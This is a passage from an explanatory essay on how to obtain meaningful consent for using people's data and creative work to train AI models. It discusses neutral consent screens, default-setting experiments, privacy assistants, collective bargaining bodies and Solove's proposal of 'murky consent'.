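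| Fixed limits on use | Makes it matter less | Makes it matter less | Makes it matter less | No help |
| Stricter enforcement | No help | No help | No help | Helps |

### Equal buttons and plain words

A neutral interface gives each answer the same size, colour and number of clicks, explains in plain words how the data will be used and selects nothing in advance. Anyone can check for these features by looking at the screen, which makes them easy to regulate, and the banner experiments give strong evidence for them. A neutral version of ChatGPT's setting might read "May OpenAI train its models on your chats?", with "Yes" and "No" side by side and no other questions on the screen.

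Equal buttons don't stop people from agreeing out of habit, though. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) showed 228 people eight invented news websites and told them the study was about first impressions of web design. The consent requests used different combinations of three nudges (features that steer people towards one answer): a preselected "Agree", a coloured "Agree" button and a refusal hidden behind "Manage options". One request used none of them. No request mentioned any benefit from agreeing, but most participants agreed to all eight, including the neutral one. Asked how much thought they had given each decision, participants answered 21 out of 100 on average.

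Participants also reported feeling more in control of their data when a request hid the option to refuse. A company that tested its banners by asking people whether they felt in control could therefore pick the worse one.

Wording is harder to regulate than buttons. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, cites research in which button labels that stressed a loss or a gain significantly affected consent, but warnings that refusing would spoil the site did not. It also cites a finding that 38% of consent platforms offered no nudge-free design, so a design rule would do more if it also applied to the platforms.

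### Asking once, at a moment that matters

A company can also ask each person one question when she is already dealing with the subject. Cloudflare asks owners about AI crawlers when they add a new domain to its network, so the question hardly interrupts them. More than a million customers had turned on Cloudflare's one-click block before it began asking. Their choices are good evidence of what they want but give no information about owners who never found the button, whereas the question reaches every new customer.

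Cloudflare would learn more about website owners' preferences if its screen had no preset answer and required them to choose. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025), new customers block AI crawlers by default, so an owner who doesn't read the question sends the same signal as one who objects to AI. Cloudflare doesn't seem to have published how many owners change the setting.

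Answers also go out of date. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 designers, artists, writers and programmers. One programmer was fairly comfortable with companies training on his code because the tools were still weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job. The researchers recommend asking people for consent when they start working with a company or publisher, and again when the technology or their working conditions change, and giving them enough time to decide. They think a developer shouldn't have to remove work from systems it has already trained if someone later refuses.

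The same answer may not suit a new situation either. Android used to ask about a permission the first time an app needed it and then reuse the answer. Field research in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) showed that this often went against people's wishes, and that a program that considered the context of each request did better. A chatbot might do well to ask when a user is about to send something sensitive, as Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' privacy panel did.

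Asking less often saves people time, but it may not make them answer more carefully. In the American banner experiment, Farronato and colleagues showed half of the participants a banner at most every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, and found no significant difference between the two groups' choices. A week may be too short to change habits that people formed over years of seeing banners.

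Companies shouldn't be free to keep asking for consent until they get it. Suppose someone who objects to tracking has a 5% chance of pressing "accept" by mistake or out of impatience each time a site asks, and the site stops asking once she does. After ten requests, there is a 40% chance that the site has recorded her consent. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments of the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that would make a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Ten requests would then take at least three years.

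### Measuring what the default decides

Some people will never open a menu, and the default decides for them. A chatbot developer could measure how many there are with a simple experiment:

1. Assign each new user at random to one of two groups. The training setting starts on for the first group and off for the second.
2. Keep the label, the menu and the notices identical, and train on nobody's chats until the experiment is over.
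3. After a month, count how many people in each group have the setting on.
4. Subtract the second group's share from the first group's.

Random assignment should give both groups the same mix of people. Some want the setting on and will make sure that it is, some want it off and will make sure of that, and the rest keep whatever they are given. The gap between the groups is the share of people who follow the default:

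```
share on, if it starts on   = want it on + followers
share on, if it starts off  = want it on
gap                         = followers
```

This assumes that nobody changes a setting just because the company chose it. The gift card experiment worked the same way, and its gap was about 42 points.

The gap doesn't show what the followers want. For that, the developer needs a third group of users who must answer a direct question with nothing preselected. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

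| Group | Setting on at the end |
|---|---|
| Starts on | 93% |
| Starts off | 12% |
| Must choose | 45% |

Here 12% of users always turn the setting on, 7% always turn it off, and 81% follow the default. The first two rows alone show only that between 12% and 93% of users are willing. If people answer the direct question sincerely, the third row shows that 45% are willing, so of every 100 users, 33 of the 81 who follow the default are willing and 48 are not. The setting would then fail to match the preferences of 48% of users if it started on and 33% if it started off. With 5,000 people in each group, chance would rarely move any of the gaps by more than two points.

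An experiment like this needs to test both directions. In Graßl and colleagues' first experiment, a preselected "Agree" seemed to make little difference, since most people agreed anyway. In their second, with 255 people, they preselected "Do not agree" or hid the option to agree, and both changes moved people towards refusing. A company that had run only the first experiment could have concluded that defaults don't matter.

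The result also depends on the design of the screen. Some people will keep the default if the switch is deep inside a menu but would change it if the switch were easier to find, so a large gap between the groups may mean that users don't care or that they can't find the control. The developer could tell these explanations apart by showing some users in each group a shortcut to the setting.

### Defaults from informed surveys

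A survey could serve the same purpose as the third group for less money. The developer would explain training to a random sample of its users, including its own case for it and a critic's case against it, and then choose the default based on their answers. This would be better than a default the developer picks for its own benefit. But whoever writes the explanation can influence the answers, and survey answers don't reliably predict what people click.

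Following the majority would also be too simple, because unwanted training is harder to correct than unwanted exclusion. A better rule weighs each mistake by how many people it affects:

```
start with the setting off if:

unwilling share × harm of unwanted training
    >  willing share × loss from unwanted exclusion
```

Whether the training setting should be on or off by default depends heavily on who counts as unwilling. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% of people were uncomfortable with training, including 30% who were "very uncomfortable". If only the 30% count, the setting should be off by default when unwanted training is more than 2.3 times as harmful as unwanted exclusion. If all 58% count, it should be off even when the two are equally harmful. An independent survey that explained training properly would give more reliable numbers.

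Even a well-chosen default only makes the developer right more often. It reveals nothing about any particular user.

### Software that answers from a stated policy

Researchers have tried to spare people individual decisions by building personal privacy assistants. These programs learn or ask what a person wants, then answer requests for her or advise her how to answer. *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen et al., 2016) tested one with 72 people on their own Android phones. Participants adopted 78.7% of its recommended permission settings. That alone is weak evidence that the recommendations suited them, because accepting a recommendation, like keeping a default, takes little thought. The assistant then sent daily messages prompting participants to review their settings. They engaged with these messages but changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted on its advice, which is much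 better evidence that the recommendations suited them.

Newer assistants can work from a few sentences in the user's own words. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's written privacy statement, it became more cautious. It allowed access that the participant had refused in 10% of decisions, down from 16% without the statement, and refused access that the participant had allowed in 19%, up from 17%. The statement helped most when people wrote blunt rules and followed them, as did one participant who granted every permission an app wanted. Some of the people it made things worse for had done the opposite of what they wrote, so a statement is only as reliable as the person's understanding of what she wants.

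This fits a doubt that Solove (2024) raises in *Murky Consent* about automating consent. Software can easily refuse every request on a person's behalf, but he argues that it can't weigh the risks and benefits of each request for them, because the right answer depends on circumstances that a general policy doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues found that people's choices were more regular than this suggests. The choices stayed fairly consistent within similar situations and often resembled other people's. However, their study used imagined requests, and people may be less predictable when real data are at stake.

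People also want the final say. In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), participants generally agreed that an assistant should rely mainly on preferences the user had set in advance, and they didn't want it to decide without her approval. But if she has to approve every decision, she faces repeated prompts again. One possible compromise is Liu and Andersen's assistant, which lets the user review a set of recommendations and correct the ones she dislikes.

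A privacy assistant can itself be a privacy risk. According to *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), older kinds of assistant required people to upload their preferences and past decisions to a central organisation. The company that runs the assistant also gains influence over the answers. If it trained the model to be permissive, thousands of users would send signals that partly reflected the company's choice, as web shops do now when a platform writes their robots.txt.

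### Deciding as a group

Ruth can't negotiate with OpenAI alone, but an organisation representing thousands of photographers might be able to. A trade union can bargain over what an employer does with its members' work. A collecting society licenses many creators' works together and shares out the fees, as music societies do for songs on the radio. It could also sell or refuse licences for AI training. In some European countries employees elect a works council to represent them, and Kyi and colleagues suggest that these councils could give or withhold consent on behalf of a company's staff.

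The case for a collective decision is strongest when people can't safely refuse on their own. Almost all of Kyi and colleagues' interviewees wanted companies to ask before training on their work, but some of those with employers doubted that they could say no. One programmer said "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". If his employer asked each programmer separately, it would collect many approvals that meant very little. A council could refuse without any one employee risking their job. It could also negotiate payment, which every interviewee wanted, although many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed with the company.

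A group decision will be wrong about some members' preferences. Some interviewees wanted credit for work used in training, while others preferred to stay anonymous. One designer worried that a far-right group might use a model trained on his work to make political images. He didn't much mind companies training on designs he made for his employer, but said he would be angry if they used his personal projects. A society could offer separate terms for different kinds of work, but its members would have more paperwork.

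These bodies also leave out many people who need them. Very few interviewees belonged to a union, and Kyi and colleagues note that competition law bars most freelancers from forming one or bargaining together. Freelancers were also the group most worried about losing work to AI.

Like Shoptet, a society that refuses consent for its members sets a signal on other people's behalf. Shoptet's customers signed up to run a shop, whereas a society's refusal is better evidence of what its members want if they joined knowing what the society was for and can vote on its policy or leave.

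Nobody represents the users of a chatbot in this way. A citizens' panel could fill part of the gap. The organisers would pick members of the public at random, give them several days to question developers and critics, and ask them to recommend rules for using chats. The main advantage is that people would have time to form a view on a question most of them have never considered. But after several days of briefings the panel is no longer typical of the public, and users who weren't on it haven't agreed to anything. A developer would learn what the panel thinks the rule should be after careful thought, but not what Ruth wants.

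### Giving consent less power

Solove would rather weaken consent than try to perfect it. He argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, whether the law infers it from silence or requires a click. He thinks better consent procedures can make things worse, because a company with a documented click may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that knows its permission is doubtful.

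He therefore proposes a middle category between consent and refusal, which he calls murky consent. It would give a company a limited licence that courts or regulators could cancel, and the company would have four duties:

- It must ask in a way that suits the risk. A notice might do when the risk is low, but a serious risk would call for an opt-in, or for warnings that slow people down.
- It must not use data in ways that people wouldn't reasonably expect, whatever the privacy notice says.
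- It must put the person's interests ahead of its own.
- It must not expose her, or society, to unreasonable risk.

The second duty applies directly to AI. Solove gives the example of a company that wants to train algorithms on people's data and adds a line to its privacy notice. If people wouldn't reasonably expect that use, neither the added line nor a click on "accept" would be enough.

This approach has the major advantage of protecting people who never made a choice. Nobody expects patients to test their own medicines, but Solove points out that they can still choose among the drugs a regulator has approved. Such limits would cover Ruth whether her training switch reflected a firm wish, a hurried click or no choice at all.

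The effect of these duties would depend largely on who interprets them. Solove wants companies to feel uncertain, as if they were "walking a minefield", but a small developer may find that harder to bear than one with a large legal department. Reasonable expectations are also hard to define for chatbots, for the same reason that contextual integrity is hard to apply to them. Solove's answer is for regulators to oversee companies strictly and not defer to them about what is reasonable.

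The more basic objection is that fixed limits take a choice away from people who want it. Solove accepts much of this. Some people want to trade their data for discounts or let a service track their location, and he thinks a law that overrode every imperfect choice would control people too much, so he keeps consent in a weaker form. But a court that read his duty of loyalty strictly might stop a developer from training even on the chats of someone who was glad to help, because the developer gains far more than she does.

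European governments also propose to reduce the role of consent, but in a different way. Their October position would exempt some advertising cookies from consent, such as those that limit how often a visitor sees the same ad. This resembles Solove's view that low-risk uses don't need a formal question. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position would also write into the GDPR that developers can process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Developers already rely on that ground, though its legal status is disputed. The position places no obligation on browsers. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and any part of the text could change in the negotiations that follow.

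Dropping consent therefore protects people only if something else limits what companies may do. A law could forbid developers to train on chats by default but still let people volunteer through a separate question, like the one Google already asks about recordings of users' voices. The developer would have good reason to believe that people who volunteered meant it, though it would lose the chats of everyone who wouldn't have minded but never got round to saying so.
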